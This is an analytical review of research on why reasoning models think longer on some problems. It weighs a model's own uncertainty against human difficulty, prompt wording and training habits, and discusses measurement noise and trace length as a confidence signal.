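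The encoder's AUROC of 0.83 was on ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama's success varied greatly by topic. When Seo and colleagues split the set again so that no topic appeared in both the training and test questions, the encoder's AUROC dropped to 0.58. The AUROC of a small neural network trained on Llama's own activations also dropped, from 0.89 to 0.70, but its lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Llama's activations contained some information that the encoder didn't capture, but the original 0.89 mostly reflected topic.

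A small encoder may still miss cues that a larger model would represent, so another capable model is a tougher comparison. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for Qwen. The researchers conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness.

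This result is weaker than it looks. Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as either model. Neither predictor beats that rule, so their tie is little evidence about self-knowledge. Another of their results is more convincing. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, showing it both questions and answers. It predicted those models' errors better than eight separate copies each trained on one model's record, with an average AUROC gain of 0.041. Much of what predicts one model's mistakes must therefore apply to other models.

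In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained on a model's own activations with probes trained on other models' activations, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for instance, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of Gemma, Qwen and an embedding model as they processed the same question. If Llama's activations contain information about its chances that the other models' activations lack, the probe trained on Llama's activations should be more accurate. Over the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage for either facts or mathematics.

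But any two of the models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones. When Gemma and Llama agree this often, information in Gemma's activations about its own chances also predicts Llama's, which could hide any information about Llama's chances that is found only in Llama's activations. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

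On the factual questions among these, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's activations did, by about 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model has recalled the fact. For mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any depth, and on one set of school word problems another model's activations usually predicted success better.

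This test is also biased. If a probe on Gemma's activations relies on Gemma's own chance of success, it will be wrong exactly where the two models disagree, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. But this bias can only arise if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma, so the result is still evidence for private information on factual questions.

A model may therefore well have a signal of its own competence on questions like the obscure one about the mayor. Most research on thinking length uses mathematics, where the case for such a signal is weaker. Lugoloobi and colleagues call the difficulty that their success probes detect "model-specific", but they did not test whether one model's activations could predict another's success. Their probes beat human difficulty scores, so they detect something other than what students find hard, but it could be what language models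 in general find hard. For example, suppose the text version of a problem leaves out a diagram. Students who saw the diagram might find the problem easy, every model might fail, and any model's activations could reveal that the problem refers to a diagram. Ashuach and colleagues also tested one larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and its own activations had no reliable advantage for mathematics either, though GPT-OSS-20B may differ.

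The probes can be useful whether they measure a model's own chance of success or general difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose which of five models or effort settings should answer each MATH problem, weighing predicted success against cost. They matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort at about 70% lower cost. A measure of general difficulty could produce some of this saving by sending harder problems to stronger models.

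A model could also decide how long to think by estimating its chance of success from cues in the question and thinking longer when the estimate is low. The estimate would often be right, but it would depend on the question's wording rather than on what the model knows. If we taught the model the name of an obscure town's mayor, an estimate based on how obscure the question is might not change, while one based on whether the model can recall the name should.

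### Does length follow human difficulty "rather than model uncertainty"?

Lugoloobi and colleagues counted the tokens in GPT-OSS-20B's outputs on E2H-AMC, including the final answers. They grouped the problems and plotted output length against human difficulty, measured success and the success that the probes predicted. Outputs were longer on problems that students found harder and on problems with lower measured or predicted success.

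Both accounts predict both trends, because the problems that students find hard tend to be the ones the model gets wrong. Telling the accounts apart requires holding one factor fixed, for example by taking only problems the model always solves and checking whether its outputs still get longer as human difficulty rises. None of the researchers' analyses does this. They write that the model spends more tokens on human-hard problems even when it can solve them reliably, but averages over groups of problems can't establish that, because the extra tokens might have come mostly from the problems in each group that the model often failed.

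The paper describes the link between length and failure as getting stronger at high effort. That trend doesn't support its argument, because the link should weaken if length were becoming detached from the chance of failure.

Their measure of success is also limited because it records whether the model was right after it finished thinking. GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer was correct on 23 percentage points more of the problems at high effort than at low effort, so it must solve many problems only when it thinks for longer. At high effort, such a problem can combine high human difficulty, a long trace and a high success rate. A model that kept thinking because it was unsure, and stopped when it found the answer, would produce this result, but so would a model that thought hard about a problem well within its competence. On the own-uncertainty account, the decision to continue depends on the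 chance of being wrong if the model answered now. Its success rate at low effort, or with no trace, would be a better measure of that chance at the start.

The analysis does not control for a third factor, the amount of work a problem requires. If length still rose with human difficulty among problems that the model always solves, that could be because the harder problems take more steps. Extra steps may also explain why the GPT-OSS models wrote more for sums of three numbers.

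*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) includes the kind of control that was missing. The study tests whether activations just after an answer contain a signal of confidence in it. To check that this signal added information, the researchers also estimated from repeated samples how well the model could answer each question, and included that estimate in the same regression. An analysis of length could likewise include both human difficulty and success rate. With only five attempts per problem, however, even that analysis could give the wrong answer.

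### What five attempts do to the comparison

A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of solving it in all five attempts. A group of problems classified as "always" solved based on five attempts will therefore include many that the model sometimes fails.

The same noise weakens correlations. Let p be the true success rate on a problem and K the number of attempts. The measured rates vary across problems partly because p varies and partly because of luck:

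noise variance = average of p(1 − p) ÷ K

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

Suppose the mean success rate is 0.9 and its true variance across problems is 0.03. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.9 − 0.9² − 0.03 = 0.06. With five attempts, the noise variance is 0.06 ÷ 5 = 0.012, and the reliability is 0.03 ÷ 0.042 = 0.71. The measured correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, about 0.85, so a true correlation of 0.60 between success and some other quantity appears as 0.51. With 50 attempts, the reliability would be 0.96 and the correlation would appear as 0.59. This formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman's. Lugoloobi and colleagues had only five attempts for GPT-OSS-20B, the model their claim about length concerns, though they had 50 for the Qwen2.5-Math models.

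Noise does more harm when researchers compare two explanations. The usual way to hold one factor fixed is a partial correlation. Write L for thinking length, H for human difficulty and F for the model's failure rate, which is 1 minus its success rate. The correlation between length and human difficulty with failure rate held fixed is

r(L,H | F) = [r(L,H) − r(L,F) × r(H,F)] ÷ √[(1 − r(L,F)²) × (1 − r(H,F)²)]

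In a hypothetical model, the own-uncertainty account is entirely true. The model's failure rate has a correlation of 0.60 with both thinking length and human difficulty. Human difficulty has no separate influence on length, so its correlation with length is the product of those two correlations, 0.36. A researcher then estimates the failure rate from five attempts, with a reliability of 0.71, and measures human difficulty without error.

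| Correlation | True value | Measured with five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Length and failure rate | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Human difficulty and failure rate | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Length and human difficulty | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Length and human difficulty, failure rate held fixed | 0 | 0.14 |
| Length and failure rate, human difficulty held fixed | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Controlling for a noisy estimate of the model's failure rate removes only part of the true failure rate's effect. Human difficulty is correlated with failure and measured more accurately, so some of the remaining effect falsely appears to come from it. As a result, the model's chance of failure seems to matter less than it does.

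Sampling 50 attempts per problem reduces the false correlation from 0.14 to 0.02. Adding more problems would only make the false correlation look more certain. With 2,975 problems, a false correlation of 0.14 would be more than seven standard errors from zero.

Measuring thinking length and success rate on the same few attempts can exaggerate the link between them. If failed attempts tend to run long, bad luck on a problem will raise both its failure rate and its token count. Researchers can avoid this by measuring length on one set of attempts and success rate on another.

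## Can wording or training habits change thinking length when the task stays the same?

Wording and training habits can both change thinking length, sometimes by a factor of two or more. These results are the best evidence for the prompt-feature account because the task stays the same. But new wording can also make a model more likely to be wrong or less sure that it is right, in which case the own-uncertainty account also predicts a change in length. We therefore have to check whether accuracy or confidence changed along with length.

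### Irrelevant text around the problem

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. They had GPT-4o propose additions to 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3, a model without a reasoning trace, had answered correctly. GPT-4o found an addition that misled DeepSeek-V3 for 574 of the problems, and 114 of those additions also misled DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then checked by hand which additions left the problem's meaning intact and kept three that suited any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

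They then tried the three sentences on 225 problems. R1's response grew to more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases and more than doubled in 16%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, the figures were 42% and 33%. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini were less affected, with responses more than doubling in length in 10% and 6% of cases, respectively.

Some of this lengthening would have happened without any added sentence, because two responses to the same prompt can differ a lot in length. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled ten responses per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen family. Among the correct ones, the shortest averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. Rajeev and colleagues used repeated runs as a baseline for errors but compared lengths only with the original response, so we don't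 know how much of the lengthening is due to chance.

The effect on accuracy is also less clear than the headline figure suggests. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences misled the model, so each problem had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the rate for a single run, three runs with no added sentence would give almost the same result (1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%). On its own, the question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, while the remark about cats left it unchanged. Rajeev and colleagues report that irrelevant trivia still made responses longer, so the cat remark comes closest to testing wording alone. The question about 175 is a poor test of wording because it suggests an answer and gives the model something to check.

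More recent experiments show larger effects in the opposite direction. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed long passages from Shakespeare's plays before 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and all five models they tested thought for less time.

| Model | Thinking length, problem alone | Thinking length after Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare |
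|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |

An earlier, unrelated problem in the same conversation usually had a similar effect. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it cut Gemini 3 Flash Preview's thinking length by 74%, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. (Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception on the Olympiad problems, where it wrote slightly more.)

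A rule that longer prompts get longer traces can't explain these results. Neither can the simplest version of the idea that models think longer when they are uncertain, since the models thought for less time even though they were more likely to be wrong. However, the irrelevant text might have made them overconfident. Thinking length would then still follow the models' internal estimate of success, but that estimate would have become less accurate.

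Rodionov and colleagues traced much of the effect to the decision to stop. In Qwen3-32B, the part of the trace before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it by 36%. They then took nearly complete traces, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones after different amounts of irrelevant text. The model ended the trace within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with about 16,000. Words such as "wait" and "but" also became rarer. The problem and the reasoning so far were identical in every condition, so the irrelevant text must have changed either the model's readiness to stop or its confidence in its earlier work.

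### Rewording can change the success rate

Paraphrasing a problem can change a model's chance of solving it, even though a paraphrase looks like a cleaner manipulation than a passage of Shakespeare. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics, logic and coding problems without changing the task or the correct answer. Some rewrites spelled out subgoals, while others recast the problem as a different kind of task or removed incidental detail. When GPT-4o chose a rewrite using only the problem text, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points across eight models. When it also had a guide to which rewrites had suited which types of problem, accuracy rose by 11.0 points.

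Picking the best of several rewrites after the fact raised accuracy much further, but some of that gain comes from having more attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini six attempts at each problem. When all six used the original wording, at least one was correct for 54.8% of problems. When one used the original and the other five each used a different free paraphrase, the figure was 60.3%, so paraphrasing added a modest gain beyond that from extra attempts.

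Adding words may reduce accuracy less than changing the tone. *TEMPER* (2026) reports that emotional rewrites of mathematics problems lowered accuracy, while rewrites that were merely wordier barely affected it. Neither study measured thinking length. Anyone who found longer traces on such rewrites would need to compare the success rate and solution method across versions before attributing the difference to wording. The method matters because a prompt that lists subgoals may lead the model to write out steps it would otherwise have skipped.

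### Changing one word at the start of the trace

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and changed only the first token of the trace. They used three models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced the models to start with each opening on the same questions.

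Different openings might simply lead to different methods. To test this, the researchers replaced the first token of existing traces, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. When "First" replaced a long-trace opening in the 7-billion-parameter model, the remaining length fell from 1,019 tokens to 347, but accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. Replacing a short-trace opening with a long-trace one lengthened the rest of the trace from 48 tokens to 510 in the smallest model, but only from 43 to 75 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

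The first token seems to act on the rest of the trace directly. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first token at the few later positions where it most affected the model's predictions, the difference in length between traces beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%.

A word that carries no information about the problem can cut the rest of a trace by two-thirds and leave accuracy almost unchanged. This is easier to explain if the model has learned that some openings belong to long texts than if it stops only when it has done enough work to be right. The experiment doesn't show why the model normally picks one opening over another. If it tends to write "Okay" when it is likely to fail, its uncertainty could affect length partly through the first word.

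### Long answers to trivial sums

In 2024, Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the answer in 39 tokens, then produced 12 more solutions, including checks in binary and Roman numerals, and used 901 tokens in total. On this question, the reasoning models they tested used about 20 times as many tokens as the conventional ones.

They found a milder version of this on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response from QwQ-32B-Preview or DeepSeek-R1 contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. Both models also produced more solutions on easier problems. On competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest, and R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Total length still rose with difficulty, because solutions to harder problems were longer.

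If doubt were the main reason the models repeated their work, they should have repeated it more on the hard problems, so the results count against that explanation. Difficulty for humans doesn't explain the repetition either, since people find 2 + 3 easy. A habit of solving every problem several times fits the results better. However, the researchers didn't measure the models' confidence, and checking an easy problem takes so little work that even slight doubt might prompt it.

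The models in that study are nearly two years old, but later results also suggest that thinking adds little on easy questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B answered about 97% of the easy questions correctly with no thinking tokens.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made 582 GSM8K questions unanswerable by deleting one number that the solution needs. For example, one question is how many metres James runs in a week, with the number of times he trains each week removed. The average number of tokens per response, including the final answer, rose sharply in reasoning models but not in others.

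| Model | Complete question | Premise removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning trace) | 212 | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning trace) | 246 | 219 |

The deletion gives the model a good reason to be unsure, although it makes the prompt only slightly shorter and hardly changes its vocabulary or topic. In 95.5% of its responses, R1 expressed doubt that the question could be solved, on average by the second step. It used words like "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per response, compared with about 4 times on complete questions. The longer traces are consistent with both accounts, but the own-uncertainty account predicts them more directly.

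Uncertainty also doesn't easily explain how models respond to questions that are missing a necessary number. No amount of thinking can recover the number, so a model whose thinking length depended on the expected benefit of more work should have stopped soon after it detected the gap. R1 pointed out the gap and declined to answer only 16.5% of the time, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that reasoning models train mostly on questions with a correct answer, so they are rarely rewarded for stopping without one. This is an inference that Fan and colleagues did not test.

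### Training a model to write more or less

They tested whether the habit spreads through training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, such as a request for the value of ln(a + b). The model then wrote much longer responses to both complete and incomplete GSM8K questions. Training on 50 unanswerable formulas can hardly have changed which word problems the model could solve, so it had probably picked up R1's style.

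To shorten thinking instead, Chen and colleagues sampled correct responses from QwQ-32B-Preview, cut out redundant solutions and trained the model to prefer the shorter versions. On 500 competition problems, it then used 48.6% fewer tokens at about the same accuracy. The prompts and accuracy stayed much the same, so the training must have changed what makes the model stop.

Sensitivity to irrelevant text may also come from training. Rodionov and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The three reasoning versions wrote 20% to 29% less when a long irrelevant passage came before the problem, while the version without a reasoning trace wrote 26% more.

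### A transformer trained to copy a search

It is hard to say how many steps a problem in natural language requires. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Performative Thinking?* by training a transformer to find a path from a start to a goal in mazes of 30 by 30 squares. For reasoning traces, they used records of a search algorithm called A*.

A* keeps a list of squares it has reached. At each step it picks the square with the lowest value of

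f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h estimates the number still needed. Here h was the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. The algorithm then adds the neighbours of that square to the list and repeats until it picks the goal. The trace has a "create" entry for every square added and a "close" entry for every square picked, so its length is exactly proportional to the work A* has to do. One example has a goal four moves from the start with no walls in between, and its trace has 25 entries, 17 "create" and 8 "close".

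The researchers generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They then trained a model of about 380 million parameters from random weights on the mazes, traces and solutions. On 1,000 new Wilson mazes, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its trace length roughly matched the work A* needed.

Then they removed the obstacles between start and goal. The model solved only 5 of 100 such grids. Its trace lengths were almost unrelated to the correct ones, and on some of the easiest grids it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. On mazes with loops and randomly scattered walls, trace length also stopped matching the work required. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on its complexity.

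Like the hypothetical model that wrote 20 tokens for every step, the maze model could match the length of its traces to the required work without estimating its uncertainty. It only had to imitate a procedure whose records were longer for mazes that needed more search. When the grids looked unfamiliar, length no longer matched the required work. However, the comparison used scatter plots and did not measure how far each type of maze was from the training data. The model also failed on nearly all the open grids, where its traces were very long, so we can't tell whether the errors lengthened the traces or the unfamiliar layout caused both.

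A small model trained from scratch also provides only limited evidence about a large one. This model was trained on one kind of maze and one search method, whereas a large language model has been trained on so many kinds of text that few prompts are as unfamiliar to it as an open grid was to the maze model. The maze model also learned only to predict the next token of a trace, while most reasoning models are rewarded for correct answers, which favors using any signal that more thinking would help. The experiment makes imitation a credible explanation for large models, but only tests on those models can establish it.

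### Fine-tuned models with nearly constant traces

*m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) offers a comparison with larger models. The researchers gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a map of a road junction and a street-level photograph taken there, and asked which of the marked directions the camera faced. They divided 200 examples into three groups by how long people took to answer.

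Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew longer from the easiest group to the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% to 50%. Its traces were therefore longest where people were slow and the model itself was often wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct wrote long traces, with no consistent trend in length across the groups. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 4,400 correct traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 43.9%, but its traces became short and almost equal in length across all three groups.

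The fine-tuned model therefore never gained the variation seen in Gemini 3 Pro, rather than having it and losing it. It was still wrong more than half the time, yet it didn't think longer on the examples that people found hard. The demonstrations may explain this. In the published example, the trace describes the photograph, compares each direction with the map and then concludes. A model that has learned this template will write about the same amount for every photograph, regardless of difficulty or its own uncertainty.

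### How a reward could teach either cue

Reinforcement learning needn't give every response the same length, because it rewards results and leaves the model to find a way of getting them. Suppose the reward is

reward = correctness − λ × thinking length,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of a token. It has the same form as the penalty Graves used for his halting unit. As in the rule Wang sets out, the model should stop once another token would raise its chance of success by less than λ. It can't observe that point in advance, so training will reinforce any cue that predicts it.

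A made-up example shows how little the reward may depend on which cue the model uses. Suppose λ is 0.0002 and the model chooses between a trace of 300 tokens and one of 1,000. On half the problems, the longer trace raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, and on the other half only from 95% to 96%.

| Type of problem | Average reward, 300 tokens | Average reward, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
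| Long trace helps a lot | 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| Long trace hardly helps | 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89 | 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76 |

A model that always writes the long trace earns 0.68 on average. If it uses a surface feature that identifies the type of problem correctly 90% of the time, it earns 0.726. With an internal success estimate that is right 95% of the time, it would earn 0.735. The surface feature therefore provides most of the gain, and the internal estimate adds only about 0.01 more. If a model learned the surface feature first, training would put little pressure on it to switch to the internal estimate.

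There is also a reason to expect thinking length to depend more on the model's internal estimate of its chance of success than on wording. As training improves the model, problems that once needed long traces stop needing them, though their wording stays the same. A rule based on the estimate can adjust to this change, unlike one based on wording. Both arguments are inferences from how such training works, and they don't settle what any particular model has learned.

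Developers could try to make thinking length depend more on the model's internal estimate by tying length to the model's own success rate on each training question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) gives a reason to do so. It reports that response length made little difference to accuracy on questions that models found easy or almost never solved. On questions they solved some of the time, accuracy was highest when responses were about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. The paper recommends focusing length control on those questions.

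As an illustration, a developer could sample 16 attempts at each question, calculate the success rate p and penalise only the tokens beyond a budget such as

budget = 500 + 8,000 × p(1 − p).

A question that the model always or never solves would get 500 tokens, and one it solves half the time would get 2,500. But only the training software has access to the success rate p, so the model has to predict the budget from the prompt. Because topic and format can predict success well, the model's thinking length could closely follow its success rate even if it had learned only surface features.

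## When the prompt is held fixed, are longer traces less certain?

Wrong attempts at a problem tend to be longer than right ones, at least in the small models researchers have tested this way. It is harder to show that lower certainty causes the extra length, because a mistake can lengthen a trace without making the model less certain, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose we send one question to one model 20 times under the same settings, and one trace takes 2,000 tokens while another takes 8,000. Neither the question's surface features nor its difficulty for humans can explain the difference, because both are the same every time.

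The same argument rules out one version of the own-uncertainty account. The model has one success rate on the question, say 60%, and its activations before the first token are identical in every run, so a success estimate formed at that point can't explain why some traces are longer than others. Repeated sampling therefore tests only the later decisions about when to stop. If the model's uncertainty affects those decisions, it should write longer traces in the runs where it is less sure of its candidate answer.

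Most studies use wrong answers as a stand-in for low confidence because they are easy to count, but the stand-in is imperfect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed. For Qwen3-8B on 500 competition problems, they agreed 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Agreement between samples is a common measure of certainty, and by that measure reasoning made this model more certain of its mistakes.

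### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

*ShorterBetter* (2025), a paper about training models to think more briefly, makes the most direct comparison. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 30 problems from each of five mathematics sets. They dropped problems where the ten responses were all right or all wrong, then compared the average lengths of the wrong and right responses to each remaining problem. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

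Token limits can produce part of a gap like this. A trace that hits the limit never reaches an answer, so it counts as wrong, and it is also as long as a trace can get. A model stuck in a loop would produce many such traces regardless of its confidence. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) excluded truncated responses from Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small. Wrong traces were still longer on all four question sets, with medians 1.33 to 4.79 times those of right traces. However, that comparison mixes different questions and models, so it shows only that truncation doesn't fully explain such gaps.

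### The dispute over length as a confidence signal

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long trace can warn users that an answer may be wrong. They used ten question sets, mostly exams and factual questions, and models built from Qwen2.5. For OpenThinker2-32B, ranking answers from shortest trace to longest separated right from wrong with an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on a graduate-level exam to 0.81 on TriviaQA. Asking the models to state their confidence worked about equally well. Before reasoning training, trace length predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, and Devic and colleagues conclude that the training creates the signal.

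Althoubi disagrees. On the competition problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in four models that were reasoning and 0.878 in four that weren't. Gemma-3-27B, which according to Althoubi has had no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.929. But two of the four non-reasoning models were Qwen3 models that had been trained to reason and had thinking switched off, so only the two Gemma models test Devic and colleagues' claim.

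Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses are one reason. Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions. If it knew 18% of the answers and guessed the rest, more than half of its correct answers were luck. Nothing in the model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so no confidence signal could then exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Format may also explain much of the drop of 0.079 to 0.220 that Althoubi found outside the original competition set, since two of the four other benchmarks were multiple choice.

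The high values on mathematics are weak evidence about uncertainty, because the number of steps affects both length and error. Trivia questions are more informative, because recalling a name takes one step and a wrong answer has no obvious reason to be longer. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 200 steps, and the AUROC of length on TriviaQA rose from 0.54 to 0.68 under one training method and 0.64 under another. The model can't have learned from those problems which trivia questions need long answers. The rise is roughly what the own-uncertainty account predicts for questions like the one about the mayor, though a model might also write more whenever a question sounds obscure. Averaged over all ten sets, the gain was small, from 0.56 to 0.59 at best.

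Neither side of this dispute held the prompt fixed. Devic and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by difficulty levels that GPT-4o had assigned, and length still predicted errors within each level. But each level contains many different problems, and GPT-4o's labels may not match how hard the problems are for the tested model. Althoubi also appears to have calculated AUROCs across problems, although the data include eight attempts at each problem and would allow a comparison within problems.

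The pattern also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sampled three traces from each model for each of 150 competition problems, then sorted each model's 450 traces into ten groups by length.

| Model | Accuracy in the best group | Accuracy in the longest group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% |
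| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 100.0% | 84.4% |

They infer that long traces reflect struggle in the first two models and style in the other two. But the groups pool different problems, so the steep falls might only mean that the longest traces came from the hardest problems. It is also unclear how many failures were truncated traces. The paper gives a cap of 8,192 tokens, yet reports an average of 8,898 words in Qwen3's longest group.

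As further support, Zhai and colleagues report that redundancy varied little between attempts at the same problem in QwQ and Qwen3. Redundancy is the share of a trace's steps that they could cut from the end without losing the correct answer. It is a poor measure of length because it could hardly change even if a trace doubled in length. In at least half of QwQ's correct traces, the first step was enough. Among those traces, one with 30 steps would have a redundancy of 97%, and one with 60 steps would have a redundancy of 98%.

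On some tasks, longer traces are instead associated with higher scores. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest. Most of the other models also did slightly better with longer traces, but the correlations were weak and only two were statistically significant. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a rival signal based on expressions of doubt and self-checking, calls trace length inconsistent across models. Anyone using length as a warning should therefore check it on their own model and task first.

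### Different models on the same item

Wang compares successful and failed attempts at the same item, using the data that de Varda and colleagues released. The main analysis uses H-ARC, a record of people's attempts at the ARC grid puzzles, together with the reasoning models' attempts at the same puzzles. Its central equation is

log tᵢ = α + β cᵢ + β_LRM (cᵢ × LRMᵢ) + δ_agent + γ_item + εᵢ

Here tᵢ is the duration of attempt i, in seconds for people and tokens for models. The variable cᵢ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and LRMᵢ is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a person. The term γ_item accounts for whatever makes a puzzle slow for everyone, and δ_agent accounts for each model's general wordiness. People share a single δ_agent value because the data don't identify individuals. The coefficient β is then the difference in log duration between successful and failed human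 attempts at the same puzzle, and β_LRM is how much the models' difference departs from the human one.

Wang's estimate of β_LRM on H-ARC is −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. People took longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, and the models showed the opposite pattern. Wang suggests that people sometimes give up early, whereas models keep going. In line with this, the people who failed fastest made a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for those who failed slowest.

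Wang also fitted people and models separately on all three tasks. The models' coefficients are more useful for studying thinking length. A positive coefficient means that successes took longer than failures.

| Task | People alone | Models alone | Difference in the joint equation (β_LRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC (grid puzzles) | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT (physical and social judgements) | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
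| Cortes (relational reasoning) | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On H-ARC, failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones on the same puzzle (a coefficient of −0.23). Before Wang controlled for the puzzle, failed traces were about 2.2 times as long. Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences between puzzles or between models.

Cortes is an exception, because the models' successful traces were about 36% longer than their failures when Wang fitted the models alone. The joint equation reverses the sign, with a coefficient of −0.50 for the models. People and models share a single γ_item in that equation, and on Cortes it is estimated mostly from the much larger human sample. If an item makes models write far more but slows people only slightly, the shared term can't account for the extra tokens, and the equation may attribute them to failure. Neither sign is reliable, because each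 model made only five to eight errors on Cortes.

As Wang acknowledges, the data behind these coefficients contain only one attempt per model per item. The analysis therefore compares different models on a given puzzle. It might set a long failure by QwQ-32B against a shorter success by DeepSeek-R1, but it can't show whether any one model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one.

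Comparing models on the same item keeps the prompt constant while competence varies. On two of the three tasks, the models that failed an item wrote more, relative to their usual length, than those that solved it. Human difficulty can't explain this, since it is the same for every model. Surface features could explain it only if the models had learned different cues in training. The models' own uncertainty explains it more easily, but so does the possibility that the failing models went down a longer, wrong path.

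### Doubt, error and length: which comes first?

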